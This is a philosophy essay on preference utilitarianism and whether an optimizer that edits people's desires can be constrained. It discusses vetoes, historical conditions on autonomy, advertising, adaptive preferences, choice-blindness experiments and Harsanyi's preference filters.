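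### Vetoes an editor cannot delete

If Ann's preferences are summed, the order in which the editor changes them hardly matters. Changing the pop-star wish first would temporarily lower her total to −10, but she would still end at +30. The order matters much more if her protective wish is a veto.

The simplest veto forbids whatever the person currently objects to. Ann objects to anyone changing her dream, but she has no view about anyone changing that objection, because the thought has never occurred to her. The veto therefore allows an editor to delete the objection and then change the dream, since Ann does not object to either step at the time it is taken.

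The permission rule is stricter because it requires approval, not just the absence of an objection. Ann's protective wish is itself a desire, so deleting it also needs her approval, which she has not given. The editor therefore cannot take the first step, however few levels her hierarchy has. Zinke's reply works against protective preferences that are only weights and against vetoes that cover only what people have thought to protect, but not against a rule that treats silence as refusal.

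A preference utilitarian can't derive such a rule from the score, however, and the rule is very restrictive because it applies to changes at every level. Ann's parents may not try to make her less defensive about her dream unless she already wants to be. The rule also works only if someone can recognize an edit. An editor who can't change Ann's attitudes directly might find her new friends who laugh at pop music, so that their influence changes her attitudes. This is still a desire edit if the editor controls the process, but it looks very much like making friends in the ordinary way.

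An alternative is to base the veto on preferences recorded before the optimizer has had any influence. When Ann is sixteen, someone records what she wants for her own desires, and any later edit that conflicts with the record is forbidden. The optimizer gains nothing by deleting her protective wish, because the record still contains it. The edit remains forbidden even if the optimizer gives her a new higher-order wish, however strong.

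This stops the double edit completely. But it also lets Ann's preferences at sixteen override those she has at thirty. By then she might be sick of auditions and would gladly pay a therapist to rid her of the dream, but the record forbids it. To let her update the record, we would have to distinguish her own changes of mind from those the optimizer caused, and after years of contact there may be no clear line between them. Formal models of AI influence also have this problem of freezing people in an early outlook, which is called "lock-in". For small children there is no suitable date for the record, because parents and teachers influence even their first opinions about their own tastes.

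A frozen veto can also settle disputes badly. If the couple in Zinke's honeymoon example had both once declared that nobody should meddle with their taste in holidays, neither could try to win the other over by talking fondly about the sea or the mountains.

In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an essay on Arneson's pill, St. Jules (2024) raises a more basic objection to constraints of this kind. If forcing the pill on someone would be better for them, a constraint against doing so prevents us from benefiting them, and it is unclear for whose sake we are observing it. A constraint on our own conduct also gives us no reason to stop someone else from forcing the pill. St. Jules grants that we could add such a reason, but the first objection would remain.

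One possible answer is that rights often work like this. A patient has a right to refuse a treatment that would help her, and her doctor understands whose sake the refusal serves. This defends the veto but doesn't show that the pill is bad for Arneson, as St. Jules wants to show.

### Counting only attitudes that would exist anyway

St. Jules alters Arneson's example so that the new life is harder to look down on. In this version, the pill makes Arneson leave Sam, his friends and his career to read about science, obsessively and happily, and he ends up better off on every general measure of subjective well-being. St. Jules still thinks that if Arneson prefers to honour his present attachments, the pill is worse for him, however large the gain. On a theory that implies this, some of his original attitudes must be less satisfied after the pill, and his new attitudes must not fully make up for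 the loss.

Theories that St. Jules calls preference-affecting favour satisfying preferences but are neutral about creating new preferences that would be satisfied. They are modelled on the person-affecting view in population ethics, which favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. Like that view, they come in several forms. Presentism, applied to attitudes, counts only attitudes that exist now, while necessitarianism counts only those that will exist whichever option we choose.

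On the necessitarian version, only Ann's two original wishes count, not the editor's replacements. Leaving her alone scores +10 and the double edit scores −30, as in the right-hand column of the table. The whole difference comes from the protective wish, which is satisfied if she is left alone and frustrated by the double edit. Her pop-star wish is frustrated either way. If Ann had no protective wish, leaving her alone and giving her a new dream would both score −10, so neither would be better on this view.

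Arneson wants a life with Sam and has one. After the pill he walks out, so the pill frustrates his first-order desires whether or not he has preferences about those desires. Higher-order preferences would matter more if the pill removed his love but left him living pleasantly with Sam, cycling at weekends and teaching philosophy. He would still get almost everything he wanted, but the pill would frustrate his higher-order preference to go on loving Sam.

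Preference-affecting views can accept that people are sometimes wrong about their own good. St. Jules allows that people misjudge it when they don't know the consequences, discount attitudes they will have later, or neglect some of their own feelings. A man who refuses treatment for a phobia may be ignoring the decades of fear he will feel without it, and that fear counts in favour of treatment. Arneson makes no such mistake when he ignores his possible passion for science, since he will have that passion only if he takes the pill.

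This explains well why the pill is bad and treating a phobia is good. It works less well for the friend and the unfamiliar dish, because a taste that exists only if someone introduces the dish does not count in favor of introducing it. Counting the friend's existing disposition to love the dish could solve this, but would require an account of which dispositions count. Ann may be just as disposed to love painting, and a suggestible person is disposed to love whatever a hypnotist recommends.

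The view also makes the value of satisfying a desire depend on who is choosing. On Dietz's version, Choice-relative Desire Satisfactionism, satisfying a desire benefits a person, from an evaluator's perspective at a time, only if the desire's existence does not depend on what that evaluator does then. A hypnotist deciding whether to make someone want *The Song of Roland* therefore cannot count satisfying that desire as a benefit to her, but a bystander who knows about the hypnosis can benefit her by ordering the book. Dietz constructs this view to give reactive theorists what they want, but finds it unsatisfactory. It implies that once the hypnosis is over, even the hypnotist can regard it as a benefit. It also implies that if the subject has no control over whether the hypnosis happens, she should regard it as a benefit beforehand, although the hypnotist should not.

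An optimizer could exploit this relativity by dividing the work. If one company creates a desire and another satisfies it, the second gets full credit because it did not create the desire. Two editors could also help each other if each is ready to change Ann's preferences should the other hold back. Her new preferences would then exist whatever either editor does alone, so they would count in full for both. To prevent this, we would have to assess what the editors do together, which means knowing who is cooperating with whom.

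Counting only present attitudes avoids that problem, because neither editor can turn Ann's future preferences into present ones. But it gives the wrong advice about ordinary choices. Dietz points out that it is prudent to save money one will want later, even if one doesn't care about it now. Heathwood describes someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine and prefers his usual food, which barely excites him. If he tried the new food, he would devour it and be very glad he had tried it. If we judge by his actual desires, the usual meal is better for him, which seems false. A safeguard that keeps people as they are would prevent them from discovering new foods they would enjoy, as well as protecting them from Arneson's pill.

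The opposite approach judges each life by the desires a person would have while living it. Heathwood tests it with an example he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers someone a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to him, along with a drug that will gradually make him want them and stop missing the old ones. More of his desires will then be fulfilled than in his present life. Heathwood accepts that he would be better off in the Brand-New Life, but says he wouldn't take it. He doesn't think refusing is irrational, because he doubts that rationality always requires people to do what is best for themselves.

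Judging both lives by a person's actual desires would explain the refusal more directly, but as Heathwood observes, the verdict then depends on whether the person accepts. The Brand-New Life would have been worse for him if he declines, but it is the better choice if he accepts, because his new desires become his actual ones. An editor could therefore make an edit count as an improvement simply by carrying it out.

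Dietz discusses a similar attempt by Dale Dorsey to separate what people have reason to do from how well off they would be. Dorsey thinks that someone with Olympic ambitions has no self-interested reason to take a pill that would make him content with competent shuffleboard, even if the pill would raise his overall welfare. Dietz agrees that the man has no such reason but finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that the pill would raise his welfare, because anyone who regards the pill as a tragedy presumably also thinks it would leave him worse off. This objection is fair if the reasons are self-interested. Dietz allows that people may have other reasons to stay true to themselves, but he expects a large enough gain in welfare to outweigh them.

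St. Jules considers a similar compromise, which counts the satisfaction of newly created desires but allows an edit only if the gain passes some threshold. He rejects it because it still imposes too much on people. A simpler problem is that the editor sets the strength of the new desires, and so can make the gain pass any finite threshold.

### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit proposes counting only global preferences, which are about a life, or a part of it, as a whole. This gives a clear answer when a person would globally prefer the same alternative "whichever way his actual life went". That is true of the addict, who minds the addiction both before and after it starts. An editor who only adds cravings doesn't change this global preference.

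Arneson's pill removes this agreement by changing the global preferences too, and an editor could do the same to Ann. A rule forbidding any edit on which the earlier and later Ann disagree would protect her only through the earlier Ann's answer, because the editor controls what the later Ann prefers. The rule therefore amounts to a veto fixed in advance, and it holds people to their earlier preferences in the same way.

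Appealing to desires that people don't know they have doesn't help much. A desire theory apparently has to be neutral between satisfying someone's existing desire and replacing it with an equally strong one that is then satisfied. Yu calls this the problem of prudential neutrality in *Hidden Desires*. His solution appeals to hidden desires, which St. Jules describes as including implicit preferences not to have one's preferences changed in certain ways. If Ann has such a desire, it counts against an edit even though she has never thought about it. But as St. Jules points out, the gains from the new attitudes could exceed the losses on all the old ones, including global and hidden preferences. The editor could also remove the hidden desire.

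Heathwood also doubts that Parfit has said clearly which preferences are global. As a young man, Parfit hoped to become a philosopher, and few desires are bigger than that, but it isn't a desire about his whole life. The addict, meanwhile, can consider a morning's injection as a whole. Ann's wish to be a pop star is also hard to classify. An editor may ignore it if it isn't global, but if it is, it needs no separate wish to protect it.

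Edits that come in small steps raise a further difficulty. Parfit prefers fifty superb years to an endless life that is barely worth living. Heathwood replies with a series of lives, each twice as long as the one before and only slightly less good, and argues that a person would globally prefer each life to its predecessor until the series reaches the life that is barely worth living. He is disputing Parfit's claim about the value of lives, but an editor could use a similar series. Ann might welcome each small change when it comes, even if she would have been horrified at the outset to see where the changes lead. A safeguard based on global preferences would have to show her the whole sequence before the first step.

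Finally, Heathwood questions why a global preference should override stronger daily ones. He compares Parfit's addict to someone who regularly enjoys innocent pleasures but has a preference against them, perhaps because of a severe religious upbringing. The best outcome would be for this person to lose the aversion. If that is impossible, Heathwood thinks they should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the weaker frustration. A theory that counts only global preferences would instead give priority to the aversion, even if it came from such an upbringing.

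## Does it matter where an endorsement came from?

An aversion that comes from a severe upbringing seems to deserve less authority than one a person reached by her own thinking. The same seems true of an approval that an editor put into someone's head. To use this idea in a safeguard, we need to say which histories disqualify an attitude, and our answer can't disqualify almost everything people care about.

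### Beth's new values

*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) discusses at length a case devised by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth is a philosopher whose dean wishes she were more productive. He has brainwashers secretly give her a very productive colleague's whole hierarchy of values. When Beth next reflects on her preferences, she finds that they fully support a life of philosophical work, and she embraces that life wholeheartedly, but the brainwashing produced both her devotion to work and her approval of it.

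The permission rule forbade the brainwashing because Beth had not approved it beforehand. But the rule also applies to what is done to her afterward. Suppose a therapist offers to restore her old values and she refuses. The dean then offers a second treatment, which would remove her remaining interest in gardening, and she accepts. If her present approval counts, the rule permits the dean's treatment but forbids the therapist's.

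Frankfurt thinks Beth's past doesn't affect whether she is responsible for what she does. He writes that if someone acts on a desire and is wholeheartedly behind it, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Mele (2025) quotes and rejects this passage in *Moral Responsibility*. Frankfurt adds only that the person's attitudes must fit reasonably well into the rest of his psychology. This condition excludes a stray craving that clashes with everything else a person wants, but not Beth's values, because the brainwashers replaced the whole set. Thorough editing therefore meets this condition more easily than clumsy editing.

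According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), manipulation or oppression can taint people's judgements about their own desires as much as it taints their everyday decisions. Requiring a further judgement to approve these ones restarts the regress that troubled Frankfurt, so several philosophers have added conditions on how the approval came about.

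### Conditions on history

Dworkin (1981) holds in *The Concept of Autonomy* that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and the process of identification meets certain procedural constraints, a requirement known as procedural independence. In a later formulation, quoted by Vice (1999) in *Personal Autonomy*, no influence may make the process of identification "in some way alien to the individual".

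Beth presumably fails this condition, since brainwashing is a standard example of what it excludes. But the word "alien" doesn't explain what is wrong with brainwashing. Dworkin recognizes that he has to separate influences that subvert people's critical faculties from influences that improve them, and that an ad hoc list isn't enough. Beth's critical faculties may be unharmed, since she can examine an argument as well as before, and perhaps better, given the colleague she now resembles.

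He later described autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's first-order preferences and to accept or change them in light of higher-order ones. On this account, brainwashing is objectionable because it interferes with that capacity. Mele thinks Beth can't get rid of her new values, given her actual psychology and circumstances, and calls such values "practically unsheddable". But her colleague can't get rid of hers either, and Mele still regards the colleague as autonomous because she developed her values herself. The two women have the same capacities now, so if only one is autonomous, the explanation must lie in their pasts.

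The philosopher John Christman looks for it in how the person would have reacted to the process. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, reproduces Christman's conditions from 1991, under which a person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. she did not resist the desire's development when attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not, or would not, come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
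3. the self-reflection involved is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Beth knew nothing about the brainwashing. She would presumably have resisted if she had watched it happen, so her new devotion to work fails the test. The answer is less clear if she starts watching halfway through, when she may already welcome the rest of the treatment. The test therefore has to start at the first step, before anyone has altered her. The recorded veto depends on a similar starting point.

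Christman's conditions also make the verdict depend on the victim's temperament. If Beth had long wished that something would make her work harder, she might have watched the treatment with relief. Her new devotion would then count as her own even though nobody had asked her. That may be acceptable for someone so much like Hansel. It is harder to accept for a docile person who rarely resists anything, because the conditions give the least protection to people who are easiest to change.

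Mele's own condition concerns sudden and radical changes. One of his cases is an exceptionally nice person who worked hard to become that way. Overnight, without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and she acts on them the next morning. Mele holds that people do not act freely, and are not morally responsible for an action, if all of the following are true:

1. For years, until the manipulation, their values precluded their acquiring even a desire to perform an action of that type.
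2. They were morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which they did not consent and for which they are not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed their values and made the action attractive.
4. As a result, either they cannot bring themselves to do otherwise, or the only values that enable them to do otherwise are also products of the manipulation and radically unlike the erased ones.

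The new killer easily meets these conditions, but Beth may not, because she was already a philosopher and her old values probably didn't preclude a desire to spend the evening on a paper. Mele can still describe her self-government as "ersatz", as he has done, because he claims that the four conditions together are sufficient for a lack of responsibility, not that they are necessary. But an editor can avoid meeting the conditions just by choosing changes that the person's old values might have allowed.

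Mele also doesn't think an implanted attitude always removes a person's responsibility for what follows from it. He imagines Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite view overnight, and the next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Few readers would deny him credit for the work. Unlike the killer's cruelty, Phil's kindness was there before the surgery.

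These conditions require only that a person lack a certain kind of past. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza require people to have taken responsibility for how they make decisions, through beliefs about themselves that they acquired in appropriate ways. Mele hesitates to require so much because of Athena, an imaginary woman who comes into existence fully formed and able to discard any of her values at will. He isn't sure such a being is possible, but if she is, he thinks she could be responsible for her first action even though she has no past.

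### Blaming Beth and asking her permission

Talbert argues that Beth can deserve blame whatever her history. On his view, we blame people in response to the ill will or indifference their actions express, and what their actions express depends on what they treat as a reason for acting. If brainwashers produce behaviour that bypasses a person's values altogether, only the brainwashers are to blame. The same may be true if they implant an overwhelming urge to do something she sees no point in doing. But Beth's new values inform her judgements in the normal way.

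Suppose Beth's zeal for professional success leads her to injure a colleague in order to hold back the colleague's research. Talbert thinks that if we say Beth is beyond blame, we ask the colleague to regard a deliberate injury as she would a mauling by a wild animal. He also finds it implausible that Beth could live for ten years after the manipulation without doing anything that deserved praise or blame.

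He is persuasive about the colleague, but the dean is in a different position. The colleague has to deal with Beth as she is and played no part in making her that way. If the dean cites Beth's approval as permission for the second treatment, he relies on approval that he produced himself. Someone can therefore be fully responsible for acting on a preference even if the person who instilled it cannot treat it as permission for anything.

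A possible compromise is to let an installed preference veto further changes but not give permission to the person who installed it. The therapist may not restore Beth's old values against her will, and the dean may not take away her interest in gardening. This respects the person who now exists, but it also benefits the dean, because Beth's refusal of therapy protects his original edit. If we let the therapist override her refusal, we force a second transformation on her. That is easier to defend the morning after the brainwashing than ten years later, when she may have friends and projects that depend on the new values. Even her gratitude to the dean would then be weak evidence in his favor, since he caused that too.

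### Nobody consents to an upbringing

Parents and teachers give children values before the children can assess them, and the children later use those values to assess everything else. If Beth's values are not her own because other people installed them, then perhaps nobody's values are their own.

The objection resembles an argument about free will in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*. Its premises are that a manipulated agent is not free or morally responsible, and that an agent whose behaviour is determined by prior causes does not differ from a manipulated one in any relevant respect. The conclusion is that the determined agent is not free or responsible either. If we replace determinism with upbringing, it follows that nobody's endorsement has any authority, and a safeguard based on endorsement has nothing to rely on. Anyone who finds this absurd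 can reverse the argument and accept Beth's endorsement as well, as Frankfurt would prefer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably suggests that any plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous, leaving aside those with debilitating conditions or in oppressive circumstances. A defender of historical conditions therefore has to explain how Beth differs from someone who had an ordinary childhood.

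The obvious difference is that Beth, unlike a newborn, already had values, which the brainwashers overwrote. But small children do have likes and habits, and Mele tests the idea on two young boys. Mickey is a nice boy. Mike is a rascal until one night, as he sleeps, manipulators give him values like Mickey's. The next day each boy does something kind, which is arguably the first action for which he could be morally responsible. The philosopher Michael McKenna thinks that the origins of the boys' values can't matter at this stage, because the values children start with are "dumb luck".

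Mele answers by reversing the manipulation. If manipulators give Mickey the rascal's values overnight and he gleefully does something unkind in the morning, it seems unfair to blame him. Mickey had not been morally responsible for anything before, but he had learned from the consequences of what he did and adjusted his behaviour, so he had played a small part in forming the values that the manipulators removed. The new values are also sharply opposed to the old ones, and without the manipulation he would probably not have done anything nasty.

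This is a good reply about Mickey, but it doesn't help with an editor who starts at birth, because a child whom engineers raise to love whatever is cheapest to supply has no earlier values to reverse. McKenna suggests that for young children the content of the values matters rather than their source, because some values are so objectionable that they impair moral agency. A mild passion for cheap goods would hardly do that. If we used a safeguard that rejected it anyway, we would be judging what people should want, which consulting their preferences was meant to avoid.

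Speed doesn't separate the cases either. Mele's conditions mention a sudden transformation because his examples happen overnight. The suddenness makes his verdicts convincing, but an editor with twenty years could produce the same values gradually.

A more promising difference is whether the influence leaves people able to criticize and change their values. Vice points out that if procedural independence required people to be the only cause of their motives, nobody could satisfy it. She reads it as a limit on which influences are compatible with autonomy, and argues that even a compelled value can become a person's own if the person keeps that ability. This fits the way people leave strict homes. It also supports praising teachers who show children how to argue and criticizing those who punish every question.

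But critical ability may not be enough. Vice notes Mele's argument that people may reflect critically on values others have imposed on them and still endorse them, because those values influence the decision. Vice also describes a wife who sincerely chooses to dedicate her life to her husband's comfort, having never learned that other lives were open to her. She may reason faultlessly about the lives she knows of. A better upbringing would have introduced her to people who lived differently, but an editor who controls everyone she meets can prevent that.

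The table applies the conditions to one attitude, a wholehearted devotion to work, with three different histories.

| Account | Brainwashers install it in Beth | Parents teach it in an ordinary childhood | Engineers shape a child from birth to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Her own | Her own | Her own |
| Dworkin, procedural independence | Not her own | Her own, unless the teaching subverted her ability to reflect | Depends on whether the engineers subverted that ability |
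| Christman, no resistance | Not her own, if she would have resisted | Her own, if she did not and would not have resisted | Often her own, since she may have had no reason to resist |
| Mele, four conditions | They disqualify it only if her old values precluded it | They do not disqualify it | They do not disqualify it |

The entry for ordinary childhood under Christman's test is less favorable than it looks. Many adults who love music fought their parents over piano practice as children. If they were resisting the development of their love of music, they may fail the test.

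### Advertisers, novelists and repeat customers

Economists had a version of this argument before most philosophers did. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith claimed that production in rich societies increasingly creates the wants it satisfies, through advertising and through people's efforts to keep up with their neighbours. He called this the dependence effect. He argued that if a want would not exist without the production that satisfies it, the importance of satisfying the want can't justify that production. The preference adjustment machine also creates the wants it satisfies, but in one step.

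Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that few wants beyond food, shelter and sex are innate. We learn most of the others from people around us. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but we don't conclude that literature is unimportant. Hayek also argued that a producer who tries to influence people's tastes is only one influence among many and can't determine what they want.

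He is right that a want can matter a great deal even if somebody else caused it. This is the upbringing objection again, applied to a whole culture. His point about the number of influences is more useful, because it distinguishes culture from engineering without requiring anyone's desires to be free of outside causes. A novelist is one of many influences on a reader, along with other novelists, friends and the weather, whereas Beth's dean had no competition while the brainwashers were at work. But the difference is one of degree, and it disappears if a single company controls most of what someone sees.

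In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), Robert Arrington brought higher-order approval into the dispute. He thinks that when an advertisement makes a man want to look younger, the desire is autonomous if the man accepts it on reflection. Arrington suspects that most desires that advertising creates meet this condition, and mentions as evidence that he often buys the same product again without regret.

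In *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (1987), Roger Crisp objects that people may accept a desire only because they don't know how they came to have it. Most of us have a second-order desire that others not manipulate us without our knowledge and for no good reason. If the man would reject his new desire on learning that the advertisement had manipulated him in this way, his present approval is poor evidence of autonomy. Crisp therefore asks whether the man would accept how he got the desire, rather than whether he likes having it, which is close to Christman's approach.

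Crisp has the stronger argument here. A customer who returns without regret may have found a good product, or the advertiser may have changed what he regrets, and his purchases look the same either way. But outside influences, including advertising, can also shape the customer's second-order desire against manipulation. If an advertiser first persuades people that everyone manipulates everyone, and that only prudes object, more customers will pass Crisp's test.

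### Getting used to what there is

People also change their own desires to fit their circumstances, without an editor. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour as his model of an adaptive preference, in which a causal process that the person doesn't control makes unavailable things seem less desirable. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires to suit what is possible.

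Elster's distinction depends on whether Ann, the would-be pop star, directs the change in her preferences. If she finds herself thinking that all singers are shallow, without noticing why, she resembles the fox. If she admits that she would love to sing on a stage, accepts that she never will, and takes up painting in the hope of coming to love it, she is planning her character. She may end up equally content with painting in both cases.

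Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) makes a good case that this judges the fox too harshly. He argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's reflective endorsement distinguishes these from the rest. At thirty, Ann may realize that her love of painting began as a way to forget singing, and find that she still endorses it. It would be strange to tell her that the preference doesn't count because she didn't plan it at sixteen.

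Bruckner's test works less well when someone else has removed the options. Parents who want Ann to forget about singing can cancel her lessons, sell the piano and wait. They never change her preferences directly, and Ann may take up painting deliberately, so hers isn't a case of sour grapes. If she later endorses the result, she also passes Bruckner's test. A rule against desire edits therefore also has to cover removing options in order to change what others want. Otherwise an optimizer can remove options, let people adapt, and get the same score as if it had edited their desires directly.

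Some removals are harmless, as when a family stops keeping sweets in the house. To tell these from harmful ones, we could ask whether Ann would endorse her parents' plan as well as her love of painting. She might well say yes at thirty, but by then the plan will have had fourteen years to influence her answer.

### Arguing for opinions one never held

All of these tests assume that people can tell what they endorse. Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that an account of autonomy based on self-reflection appears to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Experiments on "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped or altered their choice, suggest that the problem can be severe.

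In *Lifting The Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral opinions that changed after they filled it in. Corbyn's *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality* reports that 160 volunteers rated their agreement with 12 statements on two pages, some about general moral principles and others about issues in the news. When a volunteer turned the first page over, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled away a slip of paper and revealed a second set of statements underneath. Two of these meant the opposite of the originals, but the volunteer's ratings were still beside them, so someone who had agreed that a practice should be illegal now appeared to have agreed that it should be legal.

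The experimenters then asked the volunteers to explain their answers. Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69 per cent of the volunteers missed at least one of the two. Fifty-three per cent of the volunteers argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one reversed statement.

These volunteers might have been defending what they believed they had written, without any change in their opinions. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, that tested for lasting change. The experimenters secretly altered some of the participants' answers about political issues. In the first experiment, participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to give reasons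 for them. When the experimenters asked about the same issues later in the session and again a week later, both groups had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons. The second experiment produced the same pattern.

In these experiments, asking people to explain a false attitude strengthened it. This is the most worrying result for the safeguard, because we might hope to detect implanted attitudes by asking people to reflect on them and explain why they hold them. The experimenters didn't sedate anyone or damage their ability to reason, so a test of critical capacity alone would have missed the manipulation. Christman's test does better, since most participants would surely have objected if they had seen the experimenters alter their answers. But we can apply it only because we know about the alteration, so it wouldn't have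 helped the participants protect themselves.

Hall, in *How To Change the Opinion On Opinion Change*, describes the results as a threat to the foundations of survey psychology. They do show that a stated opinion can be much less stable than it looks, but a follow-up after one week can't show whether the shift lasts for months. The results also don't show that every conviction is equally easy to reverse, and many participants did correct the false answers.

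The surveys also covered first-order attitudes, such as what the law should allow, and not which desires people wanted to have. Higher-order attitudes might be easier to reverse, because most people have thought less about their own desires than about taxes or surveillance. But they might be harder to reverse in the cases that matter most, since an unwilling addict has daily reminders that he hates his craving. An experimenter could test this by asking smokers how much they want to be rid of the desire to smoke, reversing some of the answers, and asking again a week later.

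The outcome would matter for the recorded veto, because whoever keeps Ann's record could alter it. If higher-order attitudes are as easy to reverse as the political attitudes, she might read the altered version and explain why she had always felt that way.

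## Harsanyi's rule for which preferences count

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), which Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the economist John Harsanyi adjusts people's preferences before adding them up. He replaces the preferences people show with the ones they would have if they knew the facts and thought clearly, and then excludes antisocial ones. This filter doesn't depend on what people think of their own desires, as Frankfurt's account does, or on how they came to have them, as Christman's and Mele's do. Harsanyi meant it as an account of what a utilitarian should maximize, so it gives an optimizer a target. It is less clear whether it also protects anyone's desires from the optimizer.

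### Manifest and true preferences

Harsanyi starts from what he calls preference autonomy, the principle that the ultimate test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. But he also thinks it absurd that we should have as much duty to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. Given his principle, he can't call a want irrational just because satisfying it won't bring pleasure, as a hedonist could. He has to base any criticism of people's preferences on their own preferences.

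Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences and counts only the true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions that get in the way of rational choice. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

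Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, a paper he circulated in 1992 and published in 1997. Ron doesn't know that medicine A is the best treatment, so he asks for medicine B, which is useless against his type of pneumonia. He would prefer A if he knew the medical facts, so Harsanyi says we should count that preference.

By then Harsanyi had renamed true preferences "informed preferences", which he defines as what people would prefer if they had the relevant information and made full use of it. This definition drops the earlier condition about a person's state of mind, but he separately rules out "spurious" preferences. These include compulsions, such as a neurotic's constant hand-washing, and fashionable tastes that people have talked themselves into.

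Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, distinguishes two cases that bear on how deep the correction should go. In the first, Jones wants to go to Chicago only to see his friend Brown, who has moved to Los Angeles. This preference is easy to correct because Jones's own wish to see Brown supports the change. In the second, an adult wants artistic achievement for its own sake, but acquired this desire through a childhood mistake about how to please her parents. Regan asks what good it would do her to count what she would have wanted instead, since that may frustrate the desire she has in order to satisfy one she doesn't have.

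Regan says that if Harsanyi means to correct only preferences like Jones's, he has to accept people's ultimate preferences whatever they are, even those that began in ignorance or psychological domination. For desire edits, this objection matters more than the general problems with asking what fully informed people would want, because an editor can implant an ultimate desire that doesn't depend on any belief, leaving no false belief to correct.

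### Leaving out malice

Some people would still be cruel if they knew all the facts. Harsanyi therefore also excludes clearly antisocial preferences, and lists sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that all our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", because his hostile preferences don't count.

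Suppose a council has to decide whether Tom may open a bakery, and adds up satisfied preferences minus frustrated ones.

| Preference | Strength | Tom may open | Tom may not open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom wants to run a bakery | 10 | +10 | −10 |
| Ula wants fresh bread nearby | 4 | +4 | −4 |
| Rick, who owns the other bakery, wants to keep his customers | 6 | −6 | +6 |
| Vera hates Tom and wants him to fail | 12 | −12 | +12 |
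| Total | | −4 | +4 |
| Total without Vera's malice | | +8 | −8 |

If Vera's malice counts, the council should refuse permission. If it doesn't, Tom gets his bakery.

Rick's preference stays in the sum, although he and Vera want the same outcome. As Sen and Williams note, Harsanyi presumably doesn't mean to exclude every preference whose satisfaction thwarts somebody else, as in competition. The filter therefore depends on people's motives, and Vera can hide hers by telling the council she is worried about the smell.

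Sen and Williams consider using a formal criterion, such as excluding preferences that refer negatively to other people's preferences. That criterion would also exclude many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. They conclude that Harsanyi has a simple moral reason for his exclusion, which no purely formal rule captures. Harsanyi more or less concedes that he has no general criterion. In a footnote he presents his exclusion as a special case of the philosopher Leonard Nelson's principle that we should disregard illegitimate interests. But he admits that Nelson never clearly defined which interests are legitimate, and he leaves the problem for another occasion.

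The subtraction in the last row is also harder than it looks. Harsanyi estimates how much people want something from the risks they will take to get it. For example, someone who risks his life to escape to a university shows how much he wants an education. But Vera's choices reflect her hatred of Tom as well as her other wants. To remove the hatred from her score, we would have to know how she would choose without it, and she has never made those choices.

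A stricter preference utilitarian may object that Vera really wants Tom to fail, so her preference should count like any other. Harsanyi acknowledges that the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart held a contrary view. Harsanyi answers that we count other people's preferences out of goodwill, which gives us no reason to count Vera's malice. I think this is a good answer, but it changes the theory. On a preference view of welfare, satisfying Vera's malice might still be good for her without giving anyone else a reason to satisfy it. Harsanyi can keep his account of what is good for people, but he has to give up the idea that everything good for someone belongs in the social sum.

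Once preferences are excluded on grounds of goodwill, it may be hard to limit the exclusions. Sen and Williams point out that most utilitarians consider other moral outlooks confused, and that Harsanyi makes equal weight for everyone's interests part of the definition of a moral preference. If preferences that rest on confused thinking don't count, then no preference from a non-utilitarian outlook will count. This might exclude the preference of someone who doesn't want her desires edited because she thinks manipulation is wrong whatever its results.

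In the later paper Harsanyi goes further and excludes all "external" preferences from the social sum, a term that usually covers preferences about other people's lives rather than one's own. The council would no longer have to prove that Vera is malicious, because her preference is about Tom. In an example from Sen and Williams, Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. His preference about her reading no longer counts, even if he is prudish rather than malicious. However, the rule presumably excludes kind preferences too. If the friends of Ann, the would-be pop star, want nobody to tamper with her dream, the optimizer may ignore them, and only Ann's own preferences count against the edit.

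### Two kinds of laundering

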